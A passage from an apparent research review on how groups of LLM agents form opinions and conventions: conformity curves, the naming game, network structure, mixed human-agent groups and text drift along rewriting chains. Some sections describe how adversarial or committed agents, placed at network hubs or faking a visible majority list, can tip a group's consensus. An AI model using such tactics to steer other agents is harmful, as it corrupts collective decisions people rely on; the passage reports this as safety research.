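With β = 2, the square root is 0.707 and its artanh is 0.881, so the boundary is 0.707 − 0.881/2, or about 0.27. A lean of 0.1 is below this boundary, and the steady states are then at m = 0.97 and m = −0.93, with the tipping point at −0.20. If more than about 60% of the agents start with B, the group will usually end up with over 96% supporting B, even though each agent leans towards A. Otherwise, the group will usually settle on A. A lean of 0.4 is above the boundary, so even a group that starts unanimously for B will drift to A.

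A test of a single agent would hardly distinguish these two cases. With β = 2, an agent that sees unanimous support for B goes along with it 97% of the time if its lean towards A is 0.1, and 92% of the time if its lean is 0.4. Both look like extreme conformists, but only agents with the weaker lean can keep a group on B. In a group with the stronger lean, the few agents that defect make the majority slightly smaller, which makes the next defection more likely.

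A stronger majority force raises the boundary. With β = 3 it is about 0.43, so a majority could also override a lean of 0.4.

The equation describes averages, but in a real group, random variation in replies can eventually push the group past the tipping point. Physicists therefore call the contrary majority a metastable state, meaning it lasts a very long time but not forever.

### How easily groups get stuck

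The team fitted β and h for each model and each pair of opinions. Below the boundary, a majority that goes against the group's lean could last once it existed. This was true of more than 60% of pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for the Gemini model and about 30% for the ChatGPT model, GPT-5 mini. A group that starts evenly split tends to move in the direction of its lean, so something else has to put it on the wrong side of the tipping point. That could be chance in the first few replies in a small group, or the opinions that agents hold when they join.

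In one experiment, researchers deliberately shifted a group's opinion by adding 35 agents that always supported "biological sex classification" to 50 ordinary agents, which otherwise favoured "gender self-identification". The ordinary agents switched, and they kept their new opinion after the fixed agents had left. This is hysteresis, in which the state of a system depends on its past as well as its present conditions. No individual agent had a memory, but the list of current opinions that every agent could see still showed the new majority. On renewable against non-renewable energy, by contrast, even 225 fixed agents had only a temporary effect on a group of 50.

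The researchers also changed the number of fixed agents step by step, from 30 supporting one option to 30 supporting the other and then back. The group switched at different points in the two directions, again as hysteresis predicts. Some of this gap may reflect slow reactions, because the team allowed only 50 steps after each change before it began measuring. If a step means one agent's reply, as in the main procedure, each ordinary agent had replied about once on average, so even a group with only one stable state could have lagged behind. The first experiment largely avoids this problem because the group held its new opinion with no fixed agents present. The switching points also matched the theory well across the models.

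Tipping a group away from the option it leans towards takes more fixed agents than tipping it back. With β = 2 and a lean of 0.1, the team's equations imply that it takes 15 fixed agents to move 50 ordinary ones to the option they favour less, but only 6 to bring them back. For some opinion pairs, the team reports, even adversarial agents numbering less than 10% of the group were enough to tip groups of 50 or more.

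An attacker may need fewer agents than that, because agents respond to the majority they see. A small minority can look much larger than it is by posting far more than the others. Someone who controls a single agent's prompt could invent the whole list and would need no group at all, but the effect would last only as long as the false list does.

### How far the claim reaches

The team describes the contrary majorities as misaligned, meaning that a group has settled on the opposite of what it would reach from a balanced start, not necessarily that its values are harmful. For example, a group of pizza-lovers that ends up supporting pasta is misaligned. The result matters for safety if the same thing happens with opinions that training deliberately instilled, and nothing in the equation suggests that it would not. But the share of opinion pairs below the boundary does not measure how often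 agents adopt dangerous views.

The comparison with agents acting alone is also indirect, because the estimate of h comes from replies to lists of other agents' opinions, whereas an independent baseline would show no list. An evenly divided list might itself change what a model says. In a choice between two labels, h could also combine several biases, including a preference for one wording. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) separates three such biases from the effect of interaction: towards one side of a topic, towards agreeing with whatever statement is under discussion, and towards the opening position. For DolphinMixtral-8x7B, it estimates the strength of the topic bias at 0.036, interaction at 0.014 and the agreement bias at 0.010.

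Other features of the experiment make following the majority unusually easy. Agents had to pick one of two opinions, with no neutral option, so an agent that would rather have abstained still added to one side's total. Starnini and colleagues call a scale without a neutral midpoint a forced-choice scale. Every model with a reasoning mode ran with it off or at its minimum. The prompt also offered no arguments, and the answer had no consequences.

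The agents also did not know what they themselves had said before. Memory could make contrary majorities rarer, because agents might defend their earlier opinions. It could also make such majorities more persistent, because once a group had tipped, its members might defend the new opinion just as stubbornly. De Marzo told Dolan that majority-following is only an ingredient of coordination and does not show whether agents can divide up work or reason about one another's intentions.

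The agents may be responding to repeated words rather than to other agents' choices. A prompt with 40 lines supporting A and 9 supporting B repeats the name of A far more often, and language models are sensitive to repetition. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) tests a similar possibility by removing the speaker while keeping the asserted answer in the prompt, and finds that most of the conformity remains. The reason agents conform hardly matters for predicting what a group will do, because the same curve produces the same majorities. But it does matter for remedies, since telling an agent to distrust its peers may not help much if it is responding to repeated words.

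The curve had the same shape at three settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are, and with five different introductions to the list. The values of β and h did change with the wording, enough that some opinion pairs could cross the boundary, so the 60% figure depends partly on the prompt. Both values also vary with group size.

Mixing models from different companies might not break up a contrary majority. Most pairs of models had positively correlated leans across the opinion pairs, and the correlation was strongest within the same family. A mixed group would therefore often lean in a common direction, toward which it could recover. But if that shared lean were mistaken, few members would lean the other way and check it.

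### One agent against a group

Questions with a correct answer allow a more direct test, because researchers can check what an agent would have said alone and whether the group improved its answer. In *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) tested 12 models that can read images. In one task, a model had to say which of two coloured squares matched a third. The researchers kept only images that the model answered correctly with certainty when alone. They then told the model that other participants had chosen the other square, and recorded the probability it now assigned to that wrong answer.

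For most models, this probability kept rising as the number of participants grew to ten, in some cases almost to 1. For a few larger models, it levelled off after three or four participants, much as it does for people. Conformity in Qwen2.5 32B dropped markedly when a fifth of the participants broke the unanimity by giving the right answer, and almost disappeared when half did. The response curve similarly shows no social influence at an even split, where only the agent's own lean affects its choice.

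Bellina and colleagues also found effects that repetition alone cannot easily explain. Most models conformed more when the prompt said that others would see their answer. They conformed about 15% more on average when the participants were authority figures such as scientists or judges, and up to 60% more when the participants belonged to the model's own group, even if only a letter identified the group. *LLMs Trust Their Own* also reports that conformity depends on the peers' identity. Models conformed less to participants described as chatbots. The 2026 follow-up described the others as AI agents, so the same majority might have had even more influence if described as people.

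Conformity can also set in suddenly. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), one agent faced five peers, some of whom gave wrong answers. Most models' accuracy held up with one or two wrong peers but collapsed with three. A steep response curve produces this kind of threshold. A reasoning model was similarly susceptible.

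Recent models still conform to a majority. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, asked frontier models the same question many times, before and after presenting a manufactured consensus. Comparing the two sets of answers measures how much the consensus moved a model, whereas a single answer would show only whether it happened to change.

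### Bad influence and good influence

Following others is useful when they are right, so a low rate of conformity is not always desirable. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) compared how much peers mislead models with how much they correct them. Four small models first answered 2,500 questions alone and then saw the answers of six simulated peers. The models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers when the peers disagreed among themselves, and 62.9% when all six gave the same wrong answer. Unanimous correct peers had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%.

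The comparison exaggerates the difference because the disagreeing peers favored the correct answer. Three of them gave it, and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Even without unanimity, this helped models keep correct answers and fix wrong ones. Comparing only the unanimous groups gives 62.9% misled and 51.5% corrected. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 95.5% and 98.2%, which suggests that the model simply adopts the group's answer. Questions that a model initially gets wrong are also likely to be harder, as Qu and colleagues acknowledge.

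They also found that when all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, 56.8% of answers that were already wrong switched to it. This matters for groups because agents that had made different mistakes would then make the same one, and the mistakes would no longer cancel out in a vote.

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, found the opposite balance in 23 larger open models. They measured resistance, the share of correct answers that a model keeps when its peers unanimously give a wrong one, and receptivity, the share of wrong answers that it corrects when its peers are unanimously right. Correct peers changed models' answers more often than wrong peers on all three sets of questions:

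| Questions | Correct answers that models gave up for the peers' wrong one | Wrong answers that models corrected |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 22.8% | 59.6% |
| Hard science (GPQA) | 54.8% | 70.0% |
| Recall of facts (SimpleQA) | 71.0% | 94.3% |

Both kinds of influence are greatest where models know least. Across the 57 subjects in MMLU, the correlation between accuracy and conformity was −0.92. Some of the correct answers that models gave up must have been lucky guesses, so Hussain and Nielbo looked only at correct answers that a model had kept when a single peer contradicted it. Four wrong peers still overturned 14.7% of these on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

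The studies found opposite effects of confidence. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) found that confident peers consistently increased conformity, whereas Hussain and Nielbo found that they were less persuasive than peers who only stated an answer. In their tests on MMLU, conformity fell from 22.8% to 18.6% when the peers claimed to be certain, and rose to 24.9% when they gave a one-line reason. Hussain and Nielbo tested more models, including newer ones, but used only one wording for each condition.

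### Remedies and their cost

Most remedies are instructions, such as to reflect on an answer before committing to it. Hussain and Nielbo tested five and found that gains in resistance came with losses in receptivity. Reflection raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 percentage points but lowered receptivity by 15.3. Another instruction, written to avoid this trade-off, required the model to change its answer only for a reason it could name. It raised resistance by 4.9 points but lowered receptivity by 10.7. In the small models Qu and colleagues tested, a reflection step also reduced harmful changes from 63.9% to 41.2% and helpful ones from 52.7% to 33.4%.

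Such an instruction can make a model trust itself more, but it adds no information about who is right. On the response curve, it acts like a stronger lean. This can free a group from a majority that opposes the lean, because such a majority is not stable when the lean is strong enough. But if the lean is towards a mistake, the instruction makes the mistake harder to correct.

Adding a dissenter has a similar limitation. One correct peer in an otherwise wrong group reduced conformity on MMLU from 22.8% to 15.3%. The Devil's Advocate remedy, which adds a peer with a different wrong answer, had no reliable effect on resistance to the majority. The dissenter helps by presenting the right answer, so a designer who doesn't know that answer can't rely on adding one.

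Step-by-step reasoning worked better than the other remedies, but only on some questions. Hussain and Nielbo asked models to reason through each question with their peers' answers in view. In the 20 MMLU subjects where an answer can be derived, such as mathematics and physics, resistance rose by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. In subjects that depend on recall, neither changed significantly. On GPQA and SimpleQA, reasoning involved the same trade-off as the other remedies. A plausible explanation is that a correct derivation gives a model evidence that does not come from the group. But the researchers divided the subjects after seeing a similar pattern across the three sets of questions, so the result needs to be tested on new questions. They expect searches and other tools to help in the same way, but have not tested this.

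Qu and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning reduced harmful changes from 63.9% to 36.5% when all peers were wrong, but also made models less likely to accept a correction. In their procedure, a model reasoned before it saw its peers' answers, and its reasoning stayed in the conversation when it answered again. A flawed argument could therefore keep it committed to its first mistake. The researchers recommend that agents check peer answers against the question instead of treating them as votes.

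### Why abler models follow in one task and resist in another

More capable models followed majorities more closely in the opinion experiments. In the 2024 study, the GPT-4 models, Llama 3 70B and the larger Claude 3 models had steeper response curves than GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku. In the follow-up, the larger model in each of three families had the higher β for most opinion pairs, but the difference was pronounced only in Qwen2.5. When choosing songs, however, models with higher capability scores herded less.

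The two findings are compatible if more capable models are better at using whatever information they have. With two arbitrary labels, the only information is the list of the others' opinions, so an agent that reads the list carefully has good reason to side with the majority. Weaker models follow the majority less often mostly because of noise, since a low β brings an agent's choice closer to a coin toss. With songs, agents could also judge titles and lyrics, and more capable models probably made better use of them.

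Experiments with other kinds of evidence fit this account. Hussain and Nielbo found that models with higher accuracy on MMLU conformed less, with a correlation of −0.64, while the number of active parameters made no difference. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) placed an agent in a moral discussion with three others. When all three opposed it, the more capable models yielded 41.5% of the time and the less capable ones 91.5%. A model can bring its own arguments to a moral question even though the question has no answer key. The more capable models were most confident in their initial position when the others were divided.

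Political labels fall in between, because a model has a lean from its training but the prompt gives it no evidence to examine. Greater capability might not help here, because β multiplies both m and h in the formula. A higher β makes an agent respond more consistently to both its own lean and the majority. If h stays the same, it also raises the boundary, so a majority can override the lean on more subjects.

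This account is still an inference, because no experiment has varied the evidence while keeping the models and the list of opinions the same. The studies also differ in how much the models reasoned. The reasoning models in the song experiment were set to medium effort where that setting was available, while those in the opinion follow-up did little or no reasoning. Reasoning also doesn't make a model ignore the crowd. Hashemi and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the songs' popularity in every reasoning trace they recorded under social influence.

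Better models may also start to rely on others only when tasks are harder. In the visual tests by Bellina and colleagues, larger models conformed less on simple tasks but were still vulnerable near the limit of their ability. Qwen2.5 32B's conformity rose almost perfectly in step with difficulty as the two colours became more alike, even though the model had answered correctly on every image when alone.

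## Conventions formed by agents meeting in pairs

Agents can reach agreement even when each sees only one partner at a time instead of a list of everyone's opinions. Researchers study this with the naming game, in which a group settles on a name for something without central direction.

### How one match spreads

A program picks two agents at random, and each chooses a name from the same short list without knowing the other's choice. Both agents gain points if the names match and lose points if they differ. Each agent then sees what the other chose, and the program picks a new pair. In the experiments with LLM agents, a match adds 100 points and a mismatch subtracts 50. Each agent's prompt lists the choices and points from its own last few meetings, usually five. The prompt describes a game between two players and never mentions a group, so no agent is trying to get the whole group to agree.

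Following a partner is sensible in this game because points depend only on matching and no name is better than another. The open questions are which name becomes the convention and whether tests of a single agent can predict it. The independent baseline is the name an agent chooses before its first meeting.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, measured how Llama 3.1 70B chooses between two names, Q and M. After a match in its first meeting, an agent repeated its name 99.4% of the time. After a mismatch, it switched to its partner's name 97.3% of the time. With four agents, the first three rounds might go like this:

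| Round | Agents | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | M, M | Match |
| 1 | 3 and 4 | Q, M | Mismatch |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | M, M | Match |
| 2 | 2 and 4 | M, Q | Mismatch |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | M, M | Match |
| 3 | 2 and 3 | Q, M | Mismatch |

Agents 1 and 2 match on M, so both repeat it in round 2. Agent 3, which has just failed with Q, switches to M and matches with agent 1. Agent 4 switches from M to Q and fails again. Having failed with both names, it returns to M 85% of the time, and in round 3 it matches with agent 1. By then all four agents have matched on M and none has matched on Q.

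But three agents chose M in every round, so M has not become more popular. If agents always chose their last partner's name, M would never gain popularity, because two agents that failed to match would swap names. The number of agents choosing each name changes only if agents also consider earlier meetings.

A Llama 3.1 agent that has failed with M and then with Q returns to M 85% of the time, but one that has failed with Q and then with M returns to Q only 45% of the time. With an empty memory, the model chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is not significantly more than half. By an agent's third meeting, the figure was 56.3%. From then on, agents meet more partners who choose M, which makes them more likely to choose it themselves.

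### A bias that no agent starts with

Flint Ashery and colleagues ran groups of 24 agents on four models, with ten letters as the possible names. Every group settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for all models except Llama 2. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, as did groups that could choose from the whole alphabet.

The researchers then ran each model 40 times with only the names Q and M. None of the four models had a significant preference for either name before the first meeting, yet most groups settled on M. To test how firmly a convention held, they filled every agent's memory with one name and introduced committed agents that always chose the other.

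| Model | Runs that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

The evidence of bias is weak for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. Its two conventions were also equally easy to overturn. For the Llama models, the favoured name was harder to displace. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that started on Q switched to M without any committed agents. In the other cases, the share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%, compared with about 25% in an experiment with people. These thresholds are rough, because the team ran each test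 only three to ten times.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may simply be reproducing what they learned about such games in training. They described the game to 14 models. Most identified it as a coordination game and stated that the best move after a match is to repeat that choice. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, point out that the models misidentified it as a game against a single opponent. If each pair kept the first name it matched on, different pairs would keep different names and the group would never agree.

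Agents may well have learned from training to repeat a successful name. But knowing the game does not explain why an agent would prefer M to Q, or why Llama 3.1 groups abandon an established convention. The objection counts more against treating these agents as stand-ins for people than against using the results to predict what groups of agents will do.

### Groups that depart from their members' preferences

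In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), the same team, with one new member, then examined how the outcome depends on group size. Calling a model for every choice would be too expensive in large groups, so the team first recorded how likely each model was to choose each word given each possible memory. With two words and up to five remembered meetings, an agent can have 1,365 different memories. In the simulations, a program looked up an agent's current memory and drew a word with the recorded probability.

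The replayed choices closely match those of live models. In a preprint of the study, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) compared the two for the model Phi-4 on 64 memories, with 1,000 live answers for each memory. They differed significantly on four of the 64, and about three would be expected to differ by chance. In the three cases the team compared, groups of live agents also settled on each word about as often as simulated groups did.

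The study covered four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B from the Qwen family) and 11 word pairs. All agents in a group used the same model. In 1,000 simulations of each combination with 24 agents, interaction changed the agents' initial preferences in three ways, all of which occurred with both Llama and GPT-4o:

- **Amplification:** Agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" before their first meeting, and groups settled on "Mexican" more often than that lean alone would suggest.
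- **Creation:** Agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups favoured "African".
- **Reversal:** Agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups favoured "gay".

Standard mathematical versions of the naming game can produce amplification if agents have a fixed preference. Flint and colleagues know of none that produces the other two effects, which depend on how a model's choices change with its memory. Four models with almost the same initial preference between "her" and "his" also diverged in groups. Groups of Qwen and Phi agents favoured "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents favoured "his".

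The researchers call these effects collective misalignment, though here too the term does not imply harmful values. The word pairs come from a benchmark for social stereotypes, but the words don't refer to anything in the game, so a group that settles on "African" as its label is not expressing a view about people.

### Why large groups are predictable

As groups grew, one word won more often, until it won every time the group agreed. Among GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", "African" won 59.9% of the time with 3 agents, 72.0% with 10, 98.1% with 100 and practically always with 1,000. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen with "Black" and "White". This threshold differs from a critical group size, above which a population no longer agrees.

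A group's size can change which word it is likely to choose. Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appears only in groups of six or more. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, notes in its summary of the study that two groups with the same model and task can reach opposite outcomes only because one is bigger.

The word a small group settles on depends heavily on luck. If ten agents each toss a coin between two words, at least seven choose the same word about a third of the time. That word soon fills most of the agents' memories, and the group agrees within a few rounds. Among 1,000 agents, coin tosses will practically never produce a 70% majority. The group stays close to evenly split at first, so even a slight asymmetry in how agents respond to their memories has time to push it toward one word. At intermediate sizes, both luck and the asymmetry matter. Some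 groups quickly agree on either word, while others remain mixed for a long time before the word favoured by the asymmetry wins.

Flint and colleagues describe the limit of an infinitely large group with a mean-field equation, which follows the share of agents with each possible memory and ignores chance variation:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents whose memory is k. The term −xₖ removes agents from this share when they have another meeting, because each meeting changes what they remember. The double sum adds the agents that end a meeting with memory k. The probability that an agent with memory i meets one with memory j is xᵢxⱼ, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that the first agent then has memory k. Pₖ(i, j) comes directly from the model's recorded choices.

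The equation contains no randomness, so the starting shares determine everything that follows. Because all agents start with an empty memory, an infinitely large group always follows the same path. Large finite groups stay close to this path, which is why their outcomes are so predictable.

A group stops changing when every agent's memory contains only the same word and agents with such a memory always repeat it. This agreement may still be unstable to small disturbances. Roughly, it is unstable if a single stray use of the other word leads, on average, to more than one further use of that word. For most combinations of model and word pair, agreement is stable either on the favoured word only or on both words. If both are stable, a large group that starts with empty memories reaches the favoured word, but one that already agrees on the other word can stay there, much as a visible majority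 can keep agents on an option they lean against.

When Llama agents choose between "less" and "more", agreement on either word is unstable, and large groups continue to use both. Large groups also fail to agree on "old" or "young".

The naming game's predictability contrasts with the song experiment, in which parallel worlds of 720 agents on the same model developed very differently. This is probably because of what agents see. In the song experiment, every later agent sees the same early accidents reflected in a public count. In the naming game, all agents start together and each remembers only its own meetings, so early accidents in different parts of a large group tend to cancel out.

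The size effect persisted when Flint and colleagues changed the payoffs, the length of memory and the randomness of the models' choices. It also appeared when agents could give short reasons for their choices, but the researchers have not yet established whether reversal also occurs in that case. The prompt asked for the choice before the reason, so the recorded probabilities do not show what a model would choose after working through the problem. All the main simulations used two words, and the study did not include groups that mix models.

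### Meeting the same neighbours

In these simulations any agent could meet any other, but real agents often deal with a limited set of partners. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) replayed the same choice probabilities in networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents that could meet only their neighbours. In the sparsest network, where each agent had four neighbours, agreement took up to 12 times as long as with unrestricted meetings.

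The network rarely changed which word the agents favoured. Of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, 40 favoured the same word in every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. When any two agents could meet, its agents chose "tall" over "short" at least 99.5% of the time, but when each agent had four neighbours, they chose "short" at least 94.5% of the time.

Fixed neighbours also allowed Llama agents to agree on "old" or "young", which large groups never did when any agent could meet any other. Even 100,000 agents agreed every time if each had four fixed neighbours. If the program reshuffled the neighbours before every meeting, the agents never agreed, so the agreement came from repeated contact with the same partners, not from the small number of neighbours.

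The structure of the network has more effect on how easily committed agents can overturn a convention. Passaro and colleagues tested this with 10,000 agents in a network where a few agents, the hubs, had far more neighbours than the rest. To overturn the convention, committed agents had to make up a median of 2.6% of the group if they occupied the hubs, 16% if they were placed at random and 35% if they had the fewest neighbours. An attacker who can choose the hubs therefore needs about a sixth as many agents as one who places them at random.

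Tests that let any agent meet any other can overestimate how hard a convention is to overturn. Among Phi agents, committed agents chosen at random had to make up a median of 28.8% of the group to overturn the favoured word in such tests, but only 12.8% when each agent could meet only four neighbours. Among Llama agents, the same restriction raised the share needed from 23.7% to 30.7%.

### Groups of people and agents

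In mixed groups, people and agents may start with different habits. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied such groups with a description game in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*. Groups of 24 played 40 rounds in random pairs. In each round, both partners wrote a sentence describing the same abstract figure, made of simple geometric shapes. They then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were in meaning. Participants knew that a partner might be an AI agent, but not how many agents were in the group.

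Chen and colleagues measured agreement as the average similarity between all the descriptions in the final round:

| Share of agents | Agreement compared with the all-human group |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 8.0% higher |
| 33.3% | 23.1% lower |
| 50% | 14.5% lower |
| 75% | About 4% higher |

A few agents seemed to help people agree, while intermediate shares of agents hindered agreement. Chen and colleagues attribute this to which side adapted to the other. With three agents among 21 people, the agents tended to move towards the people's descriptions, although the difference was not significant with so few agents. When agents made up at least a third of the group, people moved further towards the agents than the agents moved towards them. At intermediate shares, neither side adapted fully.

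The kind of description also varied with the number of agents. The group with the fewest agents settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit", and the group with the most settled on words such as "triangle" and "square". People in the group with the most agents agreed less with the final description, even though they had ended up using it.

But judging by the numbers of participants, the experiment had only one group for each share of agents, so it cannot separate the effect of the share from variation between groups. In the naming game, groups of this size can still settle on different words by chance.

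The recovery at 75% is also partly due to the makeup of the pairs. With 18 agents among 24 members, 55% of all pairs consist of two agents, and the agents' descriptions were already much more alike than people's before the first exchange. High agreement at the end therefore reflects shared training as well as mutual influence, and the study has no independent baseline to separate the two.

The harm at intermediate shares may depend on the model too. Most groups used a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. When Chen and colleagues replaced it with a 7-billion-parameter version at a share of one third, agreement rose from 0.534 to 0.725, slightly above the all-human group's 0.695. They attribute the rise to the smaller model's less consistent descriptions, which gave people a less fixed target to move towards. Prompting the larger model to stick to its own wording lowered agreement by a further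 9.6%.

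## Text rewritten by one agent after another

Agents that exchange text can alter what they pass on because each one rewords what it has read, whereas agents in the naming game could pass on only a name from a short list. Researchers study this with a transmission chain, in which each agent receives only an instruction and the previous agent's text. The method dates from Bartlett's experiments with people in 1932 and works like the children's game of telephone.

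Drift along a chain is not herding, because the agents have no majority to follow. If the agents run on the same model and have no memory, a chain of 50 agents is the same process as one agent rewriting its own output 50 times. The independent baseline is a single rewrite of the original, and comparing later versions with it shows what further rewrites add.

### The telephone game

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran 1,800 chains of 50 steps each. They used six models released between December 2023 and July 2024: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and two sizes of Llama 3. Each chain started from one of 20 human-written texts. All the agents in a chain had the same task, either rephrasing the text without changing its meaning, writing a new text inspired by it, or continuing it. Each model ran every combination of text and task five times.

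The researchers measured four properties at every step:

- **Toxicity:** a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely the text is to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.
- **Positivity:** a sentiment score from −1 to 1.
- **Difficulty:** an index based on sentence length and difficult words, which roughly gives the years of schooling a reader needs.
- **Length:** the number of characters.

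Texts drifted most when agents had the most freedom. The pull towards a common value was strongest for "continue", weaker for "take inspiration" and weakest for "rephrase". Toxicity had the strongest pull of the four properties and quickly fell to almost zero. Positivity hardly changed when agents only rephrased. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral made them longer.

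In most cases, the texts late in a chain differed significantly from those after one step, so testing single outputs can be misleading. For example, when agents took inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's first outputs were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic.

Instructions can also hide drift. *The PIMMUR Principles* repeated an earlier telephone game with 15 agents, which had been instructed to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". Without that instruction, the accuracy reported in the earlier study disappeared.

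### How a small bias accumulates

Suppose that each rewrite turns a toxicity of x into 0.7x + 0.06. A text that starts at 0.8 then has values of 0.62, 0.49, 0.41, 0.34 and 0.30 over five steps. A text that starts at 0 rises to 0.17. Both approach 0.2, the only value that a rewrite leaves unchanged, because x = 0.7x + 0.06 gives x = 0.06 / 0.3. Each step removes 30% of the remaining distance, so the value after n steps is

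xₙ = 0.2 + 0.7ⁿ(x₀ − 0.2)

The value 0.2 is an attractor. A much weaker pull leads to the same value, only more slowly. If each rewrite removes just 2% of the remaining distance to 0.2, the first lowers a text from 0.8 to 0.788, a change that a test would hardly detect. After 50 rewrites, the text is at 0.42.

Perez and colleagues did not estimate the pull of each step. For each model, task and property, they fitted a straight line that predicts the value at the end of the chain from the value of the original text:

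final value = I + s × initial value

They then treat a whole chain as one step of a longer process. If s is between −1 and 1, repeating that step converges to I / (1 − s), which they take as the attractor's position. They define its strength as 1 − s. A strength of 0 means differences between the original texts survive in full, and a strength of 1 means the original value no longer helps to predict the final one.

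Strength therefore differs from the pull per step. In the example above, a 30% pull gives a strength of nearly 1 after 50 steps, and a 2% pull gives 0.64. A strength of 0.5 after 50 steps requires a pull of only about 1.4%.

Every fitted line had an attractor by this definition, but that is weak evidence, since any line with a slope between −1 and 1 has one. A straight line also allows only one attractor, but positivity split into two clusters with the Llama 3 models, so the estimated position could lie between them, where few texts end up. As a check, the researchers estimated positions from the first ten steps and compared them with the actual values after 50. They judged by eye that the match was good.

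Repeated rewriting can also end up cycling through the same sentences. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), Geng, Mohamed and colleagues had models rephrase single sentences 50 times. When a model always chose the most likely next token, it soon repeated itself. Qwen2.5 7B, for instance, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Random sampling produced many more distinct sentences. Some sentences still came back when GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash took turns. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that switching models or prompts only slightly disturbed the cycles over 15 rounds.

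### Lost facts and lost doubts

Newer models also lose information along a chain. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed a 195-word news article through 100 agents running on Gemini 3.0 Flash, and repeated this 100 times. Each agent had to share the important parts with the next. An average of 8.8 of the article's 26 details, such as names, figures and quotes, survived in a final text of about 50 words. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The name of the city always survived, but half of the hedges, such as "likely to increase", were gone after one step. Some loss is expected when agents are told to share only the important parts, but an agent that drops a hedge and keeps the claim changes its meaning.

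In a second experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara started from ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. On an assertiveness scale from 0 to 10, the versions began between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4.

Paraphrasing alone can raise the certainty a text expresses more often than it lowers it. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase sentences from radiology reports up to five times. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the expressed certainty of 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share it made less certain barely changed. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first paraphrase.

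The two studies may be describing the same pull towards moderate certainty. Belem and colleagues chose half of their radiology sentences because they contained markers of uncertainty, so many started out tentative and could reach a moderate level only by becoming more certain. But Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also strengthened about 20% of scientific statements that were already confident, which a pull towards moderation does not explain. Telling the models to preserve certainty roughly balanced the increases and decreases, but about 40% of rewrites still changed the level of certainty.

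### Whether errors grow

Later agents can also remove mistakes. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three on ten topics, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. They split each answer into separate claims and used reference facts and an LLM judge to score how unsupported the claims were, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the three-agent chains, this hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. But factual accuracy, a separate measure of agreement with the reference facts, also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

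These were not pure transmission chains, because every agent also saw the original prompt and all earlier answers. The model also changed along the chain. The averages for each model match those for each position exactly, which means that GPT-5.3 always wrote first and Llama 3 70B always wrote third. The fall in the score therefore combines the effect of revising a text with the difference between two models. A further test with all six possible orders helps to separate them:

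| Last agent | Final hallucination score in the two orders | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.263 and 0.271 | 0.772 and 0.769 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.286 and 0.304 | 0.776 and 0.781 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.326 and 0.338 | 0.789 and 0.791 |

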